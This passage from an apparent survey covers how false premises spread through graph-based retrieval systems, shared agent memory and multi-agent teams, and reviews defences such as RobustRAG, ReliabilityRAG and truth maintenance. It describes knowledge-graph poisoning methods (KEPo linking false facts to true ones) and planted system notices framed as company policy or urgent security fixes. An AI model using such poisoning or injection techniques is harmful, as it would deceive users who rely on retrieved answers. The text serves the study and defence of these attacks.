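Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KEPo*, also found that isolated false texts tend to form small clusters with few links to the rest of the graph, which the system ranks low. Their own method, KEPo, ties each false fact to true facts that the graph already contains. They compared three methods on five settings with a graph and one without. The success rates below are averages over three datasets, and count only answers that support the intended false answer:

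| System | PoisonedRAG | GRAGPoison | KEPo |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG without a graph | 79.8% | 79.5% | 79.8% |
| GraphRAG, local search | 40.1% | 53.8% | 72.2% |
| GraphRAG, global search | 10.7% | 10.7% | 31.7% |
| LightRAG, local search | 33.1% | 49.1% | 65.3% |
| LightRAG, global search | 27.2% | 36.9% | 50.3% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6% | 46.9% | 61.7% |

The three methods worked equally well without a graph and less well with one. Connecting the false facts to true ones restored much of the lost effectiveness. Global search was the hardest to mislead. In GraphRAG, it compares the question with summaries of whole regions of the graph, and a few false texts have little effect on those summaries. Local search instead looks for individual entities and relations that match the question.

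Chen and colleagues also linked false facts about different questions so that they might reinforce each other. This raised the average success rate by less than two points in every setting. In this test, linking false facts to true ones raised the success rate far more than linking them to other false ones.

### Text and graph attacks under equal conditions

Studies of different attacks often use different questions, systems and scoring rules, which makes their success rates hard to compare. Yingyan He's master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (November 2026), compares two kinds of attack on the same system, LightRAG with a DeepSeek model and official guidance on UK building regulations. It uses 150 questions about matters such as the minimum width of an escape stair, and its predictions were registered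 before the first attack.

For each question, one attack added five passages that contained the question and a false value. The other, modeled on GRAGPoison, added five passages designed to create a false relation involving an entity that appears elsewhere in the guidance. An attack counted as successful only if, in at least two of three attempts, the answer contained the false value, left out the true one and was not a refusal.

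The thesis predicted that the graph attack would do better, but it succeeded on 22 questions and the text attack succeeded on 33. The text attack alone succeeded on 20 questions, and the graph attack alone on nine. This is evidence against the prediction, but after a correction for the number of tests, it doesn't establish that text attacks are better in general. The result also isn't a direct test of GRAGPoison, because the graph attack left out part of the original method to keep the comparison about where the false claim enters.

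Both attacks removed the true value from answers much more often than they inserted the false one. The true value was missing from about 60% of answers after the text attack and just over 50% after the graph attack. In the text attack, the system found the false passage every time, even when there was only one. Adding four more made the attack more successful because false passages then made up more of the evidence, about 42% of the cited references instead of 22%.

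A false relation that spreads through a graph might also affect questions that nobody attacked. The thesis tested this only for the text attack. Accuracy on the other questions fell by 4 points, which could be chance because there were so few questions. A follow-up tested whether the graph attack did better when several attacked questions shared an entity, which is where its advantage should appear. On those 60 questions, the graph attack succeeded 9 times and the text attack 11 times, too few to tell whether the graph attack has an advantage.

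A strict scoring rule can also miss answers that present a false premise as true. Three further cases in the thesis added a made-up notice of a 2026 amendment to the regulations. All 18 answers presented the false value as current, but none counted as a success for the attack because they also mentioned the true value. One typical answer gave the width of a stair as 800 mm in the 2019 edition and 900 mm after the amendment, so a builder who followed it would use the false value.

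### False content that outlasts its document

The thesis also found that a false claim can reach the model after a filter has removed the document it came from. The filter kept text passages only if they came from a registered list of official documents, which cut the success rate of the graph attack from 15.7% to 2.3%. In the answers where the attack still succeeded, the system had cited no false passage. Yingyan He captured the full prompt three times for each of two such questions. The false claim appeared every time in the descriptions of entities or relations, and never in the text passages. LightRAG had written those descriptions while building the graph, and they carried no record of their source document.

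The wording of a genuine 2026 amendment also reached the model through the graph, although the filter blocked the amendment's passages. The thesis tested this with the amendment in the collection but not on the registered list. The system correctly answered 17 of 20 questions that depended on the amendment, compared with 3 when it was absent and 16 when it was on the list.

Other indexes store whole conclusions. Bao and Shi's IndexRAG looks for entities that appear in several documents and has a model write "bridging facts" that combine information from those documents. In the film example, it stores the sentence "The director of the film Aylwin was born in Weston-super-Mare", so a single search can find the answer to a two-hop question. It produced 12,608 such facts from 9,827 passages.

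Bao and Shi did not test IndexRAG with false documents. But if one document named the wrong director for a film, the system could combine that error with an accurate biography of the person named and store a false birthplace for the film's director before anyone asked about the film. That conclusion would be a separate entry in the index, which would make it harder to trace an answer to the document behind it. To correct the index, someone would have to delete the false document and also find and remove every conclusion the system had drawn from it.

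## False claims passed between agents

Developers often split a task among several agents, each a language model with its own role and instructions. Suppose one agent researches a trip to the Eiffel Tower, another plans the route, and a third books the tickets. The researcher writes that the tower is in Rome. The planner reads this in its prompt and adds a stop in Rome, although only the researcher has made a mistake of its own. The booking agent then gets an itinerary that may not mention the tower, in which case it can't check the claim about the tower's location.

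Even when the premise is visible, the next agent may check only the conclusion. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from digital forensics in which models confirmed an examiner's reading of some file timestamps. The reading depended on an unsupported claim about Windows 10's default settings. Most of the models did not dispute that claim, although they had enough knowledge to do so.

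### How repetition passes for confirmation

The planner could ask other agents whether the tower is in Rome, but their agreement is strong evidence only if they reached their answers independently. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and an agent is twice as likely to report it if it is true than if it is false. Three independent reports raise the odds that the claim is true to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%, while three copies of one report raise them only to 2 to 1, or 67%.

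*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested whether models distinguish copied reports from independent confirmation, using 80 false claims about invented people. Without any report, no model accepted more than 1% of the claims. Two locally run models accepted far more of them as the number of reports rose from one to three, even when a note said that all the reports came from one source. Gemini 2.5 Pro took such information into account. Gemini Flash accepted 93% of the false claims after a single report, so further reports could raise its acceptance rate only slightly. Because the people were invented, the models had almost nothing except the reports to go on.

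Agents can also agree because they are alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. This happened more often with more accurate models and with models from the same developer. A vote doesn't remove the problem if every voter has read the same material. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that shared a feed still accepted rumours more than half the time under a majority vote. Review by a judge with access to the original material didn't bring the rate below half either.

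### A model borrowed from epidemics

Xie and colleagues describe the spread of one false claim with equations like those used for epidemics. They draw an arrow from agent *j* to agent *i* if *i* reads what *j* writes. The entry *a*ᵢⱼ in a matrix *A* is 1 if that arrow exists and 0 if it doesn't. The model follows *s*ᵢ(*t*), the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim in round *t*. The average over all agents, *S*(*t*), is the expected share of the team that has adopted it. The equation for the next round takes four steps:

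1. An agent that has adopted the claim gives it up with probability δ, the recovery rate. The part that carries over from the previous round is (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ(*t*).
2. An agent that has adopted the claim passes it to a given reader with probability β, the transmission rate. Agent *j* therefore fails to pass it to agent *i* with probability 1 − β*a*ᵢⱼ*s*ⱼ(*t*).
3. If the attempts are independent, the probability that they all fail is the product of these terms. At least one succeeds with probability *f*ᵢ(*t*) = 1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − β*a*ᵢⱼ*s*ⱼ(*t*)).
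4. Only an agent that has not yet adopted the claim can newly adopt it, which adds (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*))*f*ᵢ(*t*).

The full equation is the sum of what carries over and what is new:

*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*))*f*ᵢ(*t*)

The model's third step accounts for repetition. With β at 0.37, one colleague who has adopted the claim passes it on with probability 0.37. With three such colleagues, the probability that at least one passes it on is 1 − 0.63³, or 0.75, even if two of them copied the third. The equation thus describes a reader that counts copies as separate evidence.

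To find out whether a claim will grow at first, Xie and colleagues look at the early rounds, when every *s*ᵢ is small. They can then treat 1 − *s*ᵢ as 1 and drop the products of small terms, so that *f*ᵢ is roughly β times the sum of the readers' sources, Σⱼ*a*ᵢⱼ*s*ⱼ. For the whole team, this gives

**s**(*t* + 1) ≈ ((1 − δ)*I* + β*A*)**s**(*t*)

where *I* is the identity matrix. The growth rate depends on the spectral radius ρ(*A*), the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of *A*. If every agent reads *k* others, ρ(*A*) is simply *k*. The claim grows by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ(*A*) per round, which is above 1 when

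βρ(*A*) > δ

This resembles the earlier rule that errors multiply when *ab* is above 1. If agents forgot the claim after every round (δ = 1), the two rules would be the same. Because agents usually keep what they have adopted, a much lower transmission rate is enough for growth.

### Four agents that all read one another

For a fully connected team, or mesh, Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. Those values come from five agents, but they can illustrate a team of four, in which each agent reads three others and ρ(*A*) is 3. Then βρ(*A*) is 1.11, far above 0.025, and the early growth factor is 2.085. If one agent starts with the claim, the full equation gives these probabilities:

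| Round | Agent that started with the claim | Each of the others | Team average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| 1 | 97.5% | 37% | 52% |
| 2 | 96% | 69% | 76% |
| 3 | 96% | 87% | 89% |
| 4 | 96% | 94% | 95% |

The average levels off at about 97%. The simplified equation is useful only at the start, since it would predict more than four infected agents after two rounds. It also implies that better recovery alone could not stop the early growth in this team, because δ would have to reach 1.11 and a probability can't exceed 1. To stop that growth, the agents would have to pass the claim on less often, or fewer of them would have to read one another.

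### Why the growth condition fails for a chain

In a one-way chain, each agent reads only the output of the agent before it. Nothing a later agent writes returns to an earlier one, so the graph's spectral radius is zero. The condition βρ(*A*) > δ therefore never holds, and it predicts no growth for any such chain.

The claim still passes down a chain of agents. With five agents, the fitted transmission rate was 0.92, and the claim reached 92% of the team on average. Even if each agent had only one chance to pass it on, the claim would get through all four handoffs with probability 0.92⁴, or about 72%.

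The condition fails because the spectral radius describes growth that can continue indefinitely, which requires a loop. In a chain, the claim can spread no further than the last agent, but it can still reach the user because that agent often writes the answer.

The paper's appendix defines the chain as one-way but doesn't discuss its zero spectral radius. It reports a team's distance above the growth threshold only for a star and a mesh. The fitted model starts every agent at the average adoption rate observed in the first round, so its curve doesn't follow the claim from the first agent to the last. The full equation still applies to a chain, but for a single pass through *h* handoffs, β^*h* is a better guide than the growth condition.

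### Six frameworks and one outdated notice

Xie and colleagues then ran teams of three or four agents in six common software frameworks. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the system instructions of the first or central agent, and counted how many agents adopted it.

Every agent adopted the notice in five of the frameworks. The exception was LangChain, which passes work down a chain once and had an average adoption rate of 89.2%. Several teams included a reviewer or quality-assurance agent, so that role did not reliably stop the error. In chains, adoption rose one agent at a time. In star-shaped teams, where a central agent (the hub) directs the others, adoption jumped once the hub adopted the notice. Teams with a shared conversation adopted it within three steps.

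In the two star-shaped frameworks, the starting point made a large difference:

| Framework | Notice given to the hub | Notice given to a worker |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |

These results don't fit the values the researchers estimated for a star, β = 0.67 and δ = 0. With no recovery, a claim that starts with a worker should eventually reach the hub and then everyone else. If the percentages are shares of a four-agent team, 9.7% is also less than the 25% represented by the one agent that received the notice. The worker must then often have failed to adopt the notice, perhaps because the LangGraph supervisor, which chooses the worker that acts next, didn't call on it. The gap between hub and worker may therefore reflect differences both in who reads the agent's messages and in whether the agent adopts the notice.

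### Coordinators stop some errors and spread others

The hub results seem to count against central coordination, but another widely quoted measurement supports it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared team structures in 260 configurations on six sets of tasks, including web browsing and software engineering. It reports that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently but only 4.4-fold under a central coordinator, which could catch mistakes before combining the agents' results.

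These factors come from traces, the records of what the agents did during the runs, and don't mean that teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows that if *n* agents err independently and any single error spoils the result, the team fails at most *n* times as often as one agent. A 17.2-fold rise in failures would therefore take at least 18 agents. The independent agents exchange no messages, so their figure covers uncaught errors and can't measure how a false claim passes from one agent to another.

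The two findings are compatible because a coordinator can stop a worker's error from reaching the rest of the team, but it sends its own errors to everyone. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) supports this with networks of Gemini 3.5 Flash agents. False content spread when unreliable agents held the central positions, and accurate content spread when reliable agents did.

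### A planted instruction is not an ordinary mistake

Models are trained to follow their system instructions, so a notice placed there has more authority than a message from another agent. Xie and colleagues also inserted false claims as messages and checked whether the agents' final output contained them. Plainly stated claims had success rates near zero in almost every combination of framework and task. The main exception was MetaGPT on multi-step mathematics problems, at 46.7%.

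The way a message presented the false claim affected how often it spread. When the message presented it as company policy or an urgent security fix, the claim reached the final product in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks, and in 32% to 52% of runs in CrewAI. Agents' accidental errors usually aren't presented this way, so full adoption of the planted notice probably overstates how far they spread. The same paper proposes a defence that tracks where each claim came from, which the next section describes.

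The recovery rates near zero are also weaker evidence than they seem. To fit the model, the researchers planted a random codeword and counted an agent as infected only if it repeated the codeword exactly. A codeword isn't false, so an agent has no reason to correct it. They then fitted two parameters to four points on an average curve, and many rising curves would fit those points. Fits to logs of the message attacks gave recovery rates of at most 0.02, but another set of fits gave 0.08 for LangGraph and 0.10 for AutoGen, so the data evidently don't determine this rate well.

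### Errors that shrink along a chain

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes that models made on their own. Three models wrote on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. The first agent answered a question, and each later agent read the question and all the earlier answers before writing a new version. The researchers split every answer into claims and gave it a hallucination score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for less factual support. Their amplification factor divides the last agent's score by the first agent's, so a value above 1 means that errors grew.

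The errors shrank in both sets of 250 runs:

| Chain | First agent's score | Last agent's score | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 0.413 | 0.345 | 0.84 |
| Three agents | 0.422 | 0.272 | 0.64 |

The researchers also matched claims from one answer to the next. Agents corrected 35.2% of the tracked claims, weakened 19.4% and deleted 11.4%. Another 21.3% stayed wrong and 7.3% became worse. Some true content disappeared too, and in three-agent chains factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769. A hallucination score can therefore fall because agents weakened or deleted false claims rather than corrected them.

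The main comparison is flawed because each position in the chain seems to have had its own model. GPT-5.3's average score exactly matches the average for first agents, and Llama 3 70B's exactly matches the final score of the three-agent chains. Part of the improvement could therefore come from ending with a model that makes fewer unsupported claims. A separate comparison of model orders suggests that the chain itself also helps, since GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it went first but 0.33 to 0.34 when it went last. Chains that ended with Llama still did better, at 0.26 to 0.27.

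The two studies' opposite results make sense given what the agents could check. A model that has learned about photosynthesis can recognize another agent's mistake about it, but its training doesn't cover which data source a fictional project should use, and system instructions discourage it from asking.

### One misinformed agent in a debate

Becker and colleagues tested a case between these two, in which three honest agents debate a question after some of them have read a false passage. They used three openly available models and questions on common sense, ethics and linked facts. For comparison, they took a majority vote of three separate answers from the same model, with the false passage supplied for the same number of answers. Any benefit of discussion should show up as a difference between the debate and this vote.

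When one of the three agents was misinformed, debate was never significantly better than the vote. On the ethics questions it was worse for all three models, by 7 to 12 percentage points. A group of three can therefore look robust only because two of its agents haven't read the false claim. Debate helped when two or all three agents were misinformed, by as much as 24 percentage points when the agents voted at the end. However, one model improved in only a few of these cases.

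The misinformed agent changed other agents' answers more often than uninformed agents did because it disagreed more often, not because it was more persuasive. When an uninformed agent disagreed with another agent, it was no more likely to switch to the other's answer if that agent was misinformed. Speaking order also mattered. Other agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, compared with 0% to 17% when it spoke first.

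In Becker and colleagues' debates among five agents, 10% to 36% of the agents that began with the wrong answer had the right one by their last turn. That is well above the recovery in most of Xie and colleagues' fits. The debates used passages chosen because they reliably misled a single agent, so weaker falsehoods should do less harm.

### Claims that remain after their source has gone

Correcting an error becomes harder once other work depends on it. Xie and colleagues measured this by intervening at different steps and counting the rounds of text the false claim had already affected. The count was 1.0 after an intervention at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. It measures how much text someone would have to review, and it would rise with delay even if every correction worked.

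*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents' acceptance of a false claim changes in networks of six agents, five honest and one instructed to promote the claim. The agents exchanged messages, kept private memories and searched a simulated web. The promoter published articles on that web, and so did honest agents that accepted the claim. All 540 claims were about invented things, such as a product that doesn't exist.

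The ten models accepted between 0% and 9.1% of the claims when the researchers asked them directly, without messages or articles. After ten rounds in the network, acceptance among the honest agents ranged from 33.7% to 96.0%, depending on the model and the layout. Larger models sometimes accepted more claims. In the Qwen 3 family, average acceptance rose from 85.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model to 94.5% for the 32-billion-parameter model. The increase over direct questioning isn't purely an effect of conversation, because every agent could read the promoter's articles from the first round.

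The articles may also explain why the shape of the network made little difference to the final result, since a claim that can't reach an agent through a message can still turn up in its search results. For most models, acceptance was similar whether all the agents could talk to one another, formed a tree or belonged to two communities. The shape did affect speed. In the Qwen family, the last changes to acceptance came after an average of 3.7 rounds with two communities and 5.1 rounds in the fully connected network. Yu and colleagues suggest that agents with more neighbours receive more conflicting messages, which may delay them.

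In another test, the researchers silenced the promoter after five rounds but left its articles and the other agents' memories in place. Five rounds later, acceptance had changed by no more than 0.8 percentage points at any level of plausibility. They ran this test on only two small models, and either the articles or the memories could have kept acceptance steady.

Late corrections reduced acceptance of the false claim but didn't eliminate it. Without a correction, acceptance was 84.4%. Adding articles that refuted the claim lowered it to 57.1%, and sending a correction directly to every honest agent lowered it to 27.8%. All the corrections began in round 6, so the experiment doesn't show how much an earlier one would have helped.

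### False beliefs in private and shared memory

An agent's memory is often a text file that it rewrites as it works, and it can keep a false claim there even when new evidence contradicts it. *KEEPER* (2026) gives an example from a simulated house. The agent had recorded that it was in the bathroom and that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. It then observed that it was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. In its next memory update, it corrected the room but kept the false claim about the pot, which remained through several more updates. The agent later got the room wrong again.

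A false memory can also stop an agent from finding the evidence that would correct it. *Belief Memory* (2026) describes an agent that stores "API X failed" after a software service repeatedly times out. The agent then avoids the service, so it never discovers that the service works again. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), an agent recorded in its notes that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead. When the researchers erased that belief, the agent built significantly taller towers.

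When agents share a memory, one agent's error can reach all the others. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had six agents write to a common store for six rounds. Another agent then answered questions using only the store. If the store contained a false belief and nothing that contradicted it, the agent gave the false answer 97% to 99% of the time, across four model families. The facts were fictional and the agent had no other source, so the high rate mostly shows that it used the store as intended. The main safeguard therefore has to apply when an agent adds a claim to the store.

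Removing duplicates from the agents' memory doesn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues tested Mem0, a memory system that merges repeated entries. It merged 67% of the entries from Gemma agents and 86% of those from Llama agents, but the store still held a false belief in about as many runs as before, and a later agent can pick up that belief from a single copy.

A stricter rule accepts a claim only if two independent sources support it. Depending on the model, this rule accepted 12% to 31% of the false claims but only 5% to 13% of the true ones. It rejects a true claim that has only one source, and it can accept a false claim if an agent has reworded a copy enough to make it look independent.

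## Designs that stop a false premise from spreading

A system can stop a false premise from spreading in three ways. It can reject the premise when most other sources contradict it, check the premise before using it, or retract it later along with every conclusion that depends on it. Each approach can block a true update, because a new fact that contradicts an old one may be a correction or an error. Prompting a model to verify premises, training it on early corrections, and relying on it to recheck its written reasoning all leave the decision about a premise to the model. The designs below add a procedure outside the model.

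### Voting among separate answers

In ordinary RAG, the model reads all the retrieved documents together, so one false document can change how it interprets the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which divides the documents into groups. The model answers from each group separately, so a false document can corrupt only its own group's answer, and RobustRAG then combines the answers.

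The answers are difficult to combine because they are free text, so the same answer can appear in different words, such as "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer and keeps the common ones. The model then writes a final answer from those keywords, without seeing the documents again.

Because each group has limited influence, the researchers can prove that some answers will stay correct whatever an attacker writes in a fixed number of documents. They could prove this for 38% of the questions in RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news. Accuracy without an attack was 71%, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG, which offers no such proof. In tests with real attacks, the attacks' success rate fell from over 90% to about 10%. Most of the evaluation assumed one corrupted document among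 ten.

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, replaced the keyword count with a search for the largest group of documents that agree:

1. The model answers the question from each document alone. The system drops any document that produces "I don't know".
2. A separate classifier compares every pair of answers and marks the pairs that contradict each other.
3. The system finds the largest set of documents with no contradictions. If two sets are equally large, it takes the one with the higher-ranked search results.
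4. The model answers the question again from that set.

Suppose a search returns five documents that, in order of rank, place the Eiffel Tower in Paris, Rome, Paris, Paris and Rome. Every "Paris" document contradicts every "Rome" document, so the largest consistent set is documents 1, 3 and 4. The model writes its final answer without the two false documents.

This result is guaranteed if the classifier makes no mistakes, every false document contradicts every true one, and fewer than half of the documents are false. A set without contradictions that contains a false document then can't contain a true one, so it must be smaller than the set of all the true documents. Shen and colleagues also prove a weaker result for a classifier that sometimes makes mistakes. If at most a fifth of the documents are false and the error rates are low enough, the chance that a false document gets through shrinks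 exponentially as the number of documents grows. That theorem applies to large numbers of documents and gives no figure for ten.

They tested the method with one corrupted document among ten. These are the scores for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries:

| System | No attack | Attack in the top result | Attack in the tenth result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
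| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

The corrupted documents contained hidden instructions to give a wrong answer. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for documents that contain false statements. With the model Mistral-7B, the extra answers raised the median time per question from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds.

Some of the benefit comes from something other than finding contradictions. In one test on RealtimeQA, the researchers randomised the classifier's verdicts by reversing each one with a probability of 50%. With an attack in the tenth result, Mistral-7B scored 51% with random verdicts, compared with 60% with normal verdicts and 12% for ordinary RAG. Dropping irrelevant documents and favouring higher-ranked ones probably explain much of the gain over ordinary RAG. With an attack in the top result, random verdicts gave 55%, closer to ordinary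 RAG's 49% than to the 68% with normal verdicts.

Voting rejects a true update when only a minority of pages report it. If engineers moved the tower to Rome yesterday, four older pages would outvote the one page that reported the move. A high search rank for the new page would not change the result, since rank only breaks ties.

### Why voting weakens when an answer needs several documents

Voting works when each true document contains enough to answer the question. In the earlier question about where the director of the film *Aylwin* was born, one document names the director and another gives the birthplace. A model that reads either document alone should reply "I don't know", and ReliabilityRAG would then drop both. If a false document states that the film's director was born in Leeds, its answer would be the only one left, so Leeds would win the vote.

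Larger groups solve only part of the problem. If a system sorts ten documents into five random pairs, the two it needs have a 1/9 chance of being paired together. With two groups of five, the chance rises to 4/9, but the system then has only two answers to compare, and one false document can produce a tie.

A system could instead split the question and hold a vote at each hop, first on who directed the film and then on where that person was born. Every vote would have to be right. If each vote were right 95% of the time and the votes were independent, all four votes in a four-hop question would be right about 81% of the time. Shen and colleagues did not use a multi-hop test set, so their scores don't show how much accuracy a vote loses on such questions. *ReliableRAG*, a later proposal by Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), uses reliability to guide chains of reasoning.

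### Checking each hop against an external memory

Knowledge editing can also work one reasoning step at a time. The system stores new facts in a memory outside the model, splits a question into smaller ones, and searches the memory for each. If it finds a matching fact, it uses that fact. Otherwise, the model answers from its own knowledge. This design is meant to stop an outdated fact in the model's weights from affecting later steps.

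The outdated fact can still get through if the smaller questions don't match the stored facts. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition*, call this edit skipping. Suppose the memory holds the name of the new US president, and a user asks where the First Lady was born. If the model asks "Who is the First Lady?", it may find no match and answer from what it learned in training, without looking up the president. A question can also be too narrow to match. In one case, the memory held the invented fact that Los Angeles is in Asia, but the model asked which state Los Angeles is in.

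The IRAKE method searches the memory of edits before it splits the question. It retrieves the three closest edits, and the model picks the most useful one. The system then shows the model the question that this edit answers, such as "Which city is the Eiffel Tower in?", but not the answer, because a fact that contradicts the model's knowledge could disrupt its reasoning. The model uses that question and a similar solved example to write the next smaller question. If this guidance does not lead to an edit, the system returns to a saved point and continues without it.

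The researchers tested IRAKE on MQuAKE-2002, the MQuAKE sample without the questions that had conflicting edits. With Llama 3 8B and all the edits in memory, IRAKE answered 55.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 36.8% for PokeMQA, an earlier method that splits the question first. Removing guidance from the edits lowered IRAKE's score to 42.1%, while removing the backtracking lowered it by only about one point. IRAKE took an average of 14.6 seconds per question, compared with 5.4 for PokeMQA.

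Even when a system finds the right edit, the model may contradict it. *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an edit changes the author of Shakespeare's First Folio to Hendrik Lorentz. The next step should be to find Lorentz's country, but the model instead corrects the "mistake" and never finishes answering the question.

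Their method, DecKER, has the model write the whole plan before it sees any edits, with gaps in place of the names: "The Eiffel Tower is in [city]. The river that runs through [city] is [river]." The system then fills the gaps in order, from the memory if it finds a relevant edit and otherwise from the model's own knowledge. The table compares accuracy on 300 questions with the original facts and with the edited ones, using Llama 3.1 8B:

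| Method | Original facts | Edited facts |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT (changes the weights) | 61.0% | 3.7% |
| PokeMQA | 69.7% | 13.3% |
| EditCoT (revises written reasoning) | 61.0% | 25.0% |
| DecKER | 58.0% | 47.3% |

DecKER was slightly less accurate than the others when answering from the original facts, but its accuracy fell far less when the facts changed. It was also the fastest of the in-context methods that Wang and colleagues timed. But a fixed plan could still skip an edit. If the plan went straight from the tower to a country, it would have no gap to fill with the city.

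External memories are built to spread true updates and do it well, but they would spread a false entry just as well, as would the methods that edit weights.

### Finding the faulty hop and going back

IRAKE goes back only when its guidance has led to no edit. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Editing via Critic-Guided Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes CARE, a system that reviews the complete chain of facts. One model splits the question, and another, the Selector, ranks up to three stored facts for each hop. A third model call, the Critic, then checks whether each fact answers its own question, whether the answer to each hop is the subject of the next, whether the source sentence supports each fact, and whether the final answer follows.

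If the Critic finds a faulty hop, the system discards the fact used there, takes the next-best one and redoes the rest of the chain, up to twice. In one example, the memory contains the invented facts that baseball comes from the UK and that the UK's official language is Italian. The Selector wrongly ranks "Greek" first for the language. The Critic rejects that hop, and the Selector's second choice, "Italian", completes the chain.

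With Llama 3 8B and all the edits in memory, CARE answered 74.5% of MQuAKE-2002 correctly. The researchers then removed one part at a time:

| Version | MQuAKE-2002 | MQuAKE-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 74.5% | 93.0% |
| Without the Critic | 66.0% | 90.2% |
| Without the Selector | 54.9% | 58.3% |
| Without cleaning the memory | 55.7% | 67.6% |

The Critic helped, but choosing good facts in the first place mattered more. Every question in MQuAKE-hard has four hops and four edits. Scores there are probably higher because the memory covers every hop, so the system never has to rely on what the model learned in training.

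On MQuAKE-2002, 82.9% of the chains that the Critic flagged were wrong, and CARE corrected 63.5% of the failures it detected. These figures leave out the wrong chains that the Critic accepted. The comparison with IRAKE is also uneven, since CARE's Selector and Critic both run on DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model than Llama 3 8B. On MQuAKE-hard, CARE used about 30 seconds and 7,000 tokens per question, while KEDKG, a graph-based method without a Critic, used 14 seconds and 1,300 tokens.

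The Critic checks whether a chain agrees with the memory, not whether the chain is true. Its instructions are to ignore reality, and they include an example of a valid chain in which McDonald's created the iPhone, so Ronald McDonald is the chief executive of the company behind it. This suits a test with invented edits, but the Critic would also approve a chain built on a false entry. A version for ordinary use would need evidence from outside the memory.

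### Filtering the claims in a finished answer

A system can also remove claims with too little support after the model has written an answer. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting the cut-off for support so that errors stay below a chosen rate. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) applies this method to a system that searches up to three times before it answers.

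The system splits the answer into single claims and scores each claim *c* against the question *x* and the retrieved documents *d*:

*R*(*c*) = max over *d* of sim(*x*, *d*) × sim(*c*, *d*)

Here, sim measures how similar two texts are in meaning, with negative scores set to zero. A claim scores well if some document resembles both the claim and the question. To set the cut-off, the researchers use a separate group of questions for which a model has labelled every claim as supported or unsupported. For each question, they find the lowest cut-off that leaves only supported claims. They then choose one cut-off strict enough to leave only supported claims for the target share of these questions.

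With a target of 95%, a new answer is guaranteed at least a 95% chance of containing no unsupported claim after filtering. The guarantee assumes that the new question comes from the same population as the earlier ones and that the labels are right. It covers the answer as a whole but not the intermediate searches.

An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no unsupported claims. Across two models and three sets of questions, filtering at the 95% target raised the success rate from 56–76% to 96–97%. But the filter kept only 4–31% of the claims and left 49–90% of the answers empty. For GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, only 72% of the non-empty answers were fully supported.

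The filter was especially strict because Rehman and Yeh used only 30 questions to set each cut-off. With 30 questions and a 95% target, the standard rule for conformal prediction requires the strictest of the 30 individual cut-offs. A larger sample would allow a less strict one.

Rehman and Yeh did not test their score on planted false documents, and it offers little protection against them. A claim copied from a false document closely resembles that document, so it gets a high score. Accurate documents can also support the hops that follow a false hop, as in the earlier search for the river at the Eiffel Tower. An attacker who plants documents after the researchers have set the cut-off also breaks the assumption that new questions resemble earlier ones. A true update passes the filter if a retrieved document supports it, but at strict settings the filter also removes most true claims.

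### Recording what each conclusion depends on

If a false premise gets past every check, the system has to find the conclusions that used it. Truth maintenance systems keep a record for this purpose. Jon Doyle's 1979 version stores the reasons for each belief and marks the belief "in" or "out". When a reason fails, the program looks for another and marks the belief "out" if there is none. Johan de Kleer's 1986 version labels each conclusion with every minimal set of assumptions that would support it.

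Consider a travel planner with five beliefs, two of which are assumptions. It also knows that Rome and Florence are in Italy.

| Belief | Reason | Sets of assumptions that support it | After withdrawing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The Eiffel Tower is in Rome | Assumption | {A} | Out |
| B. The traveller's hotel is in Florence | Assumption | {B} | In |
| C. The tower is in Italy | A | {A} | Out |
| D. The tower's ticket sellers speak Italian | C | {A} | Out |
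| E. The traveller needs an Italian phrasebook | D, or B | {A}, {B} | In |

When the planner withdraws A, it also withdraws C and D, since every set that supports them contains A. The phrasebook stays on the list because the hotel is a sufficient reason to take one. A language model may wrongly remove the phrasebook too. In the experiment by Park, Lim and Choi described earlier, models often abandoned an answer after a retraction even though another reason still supported it.

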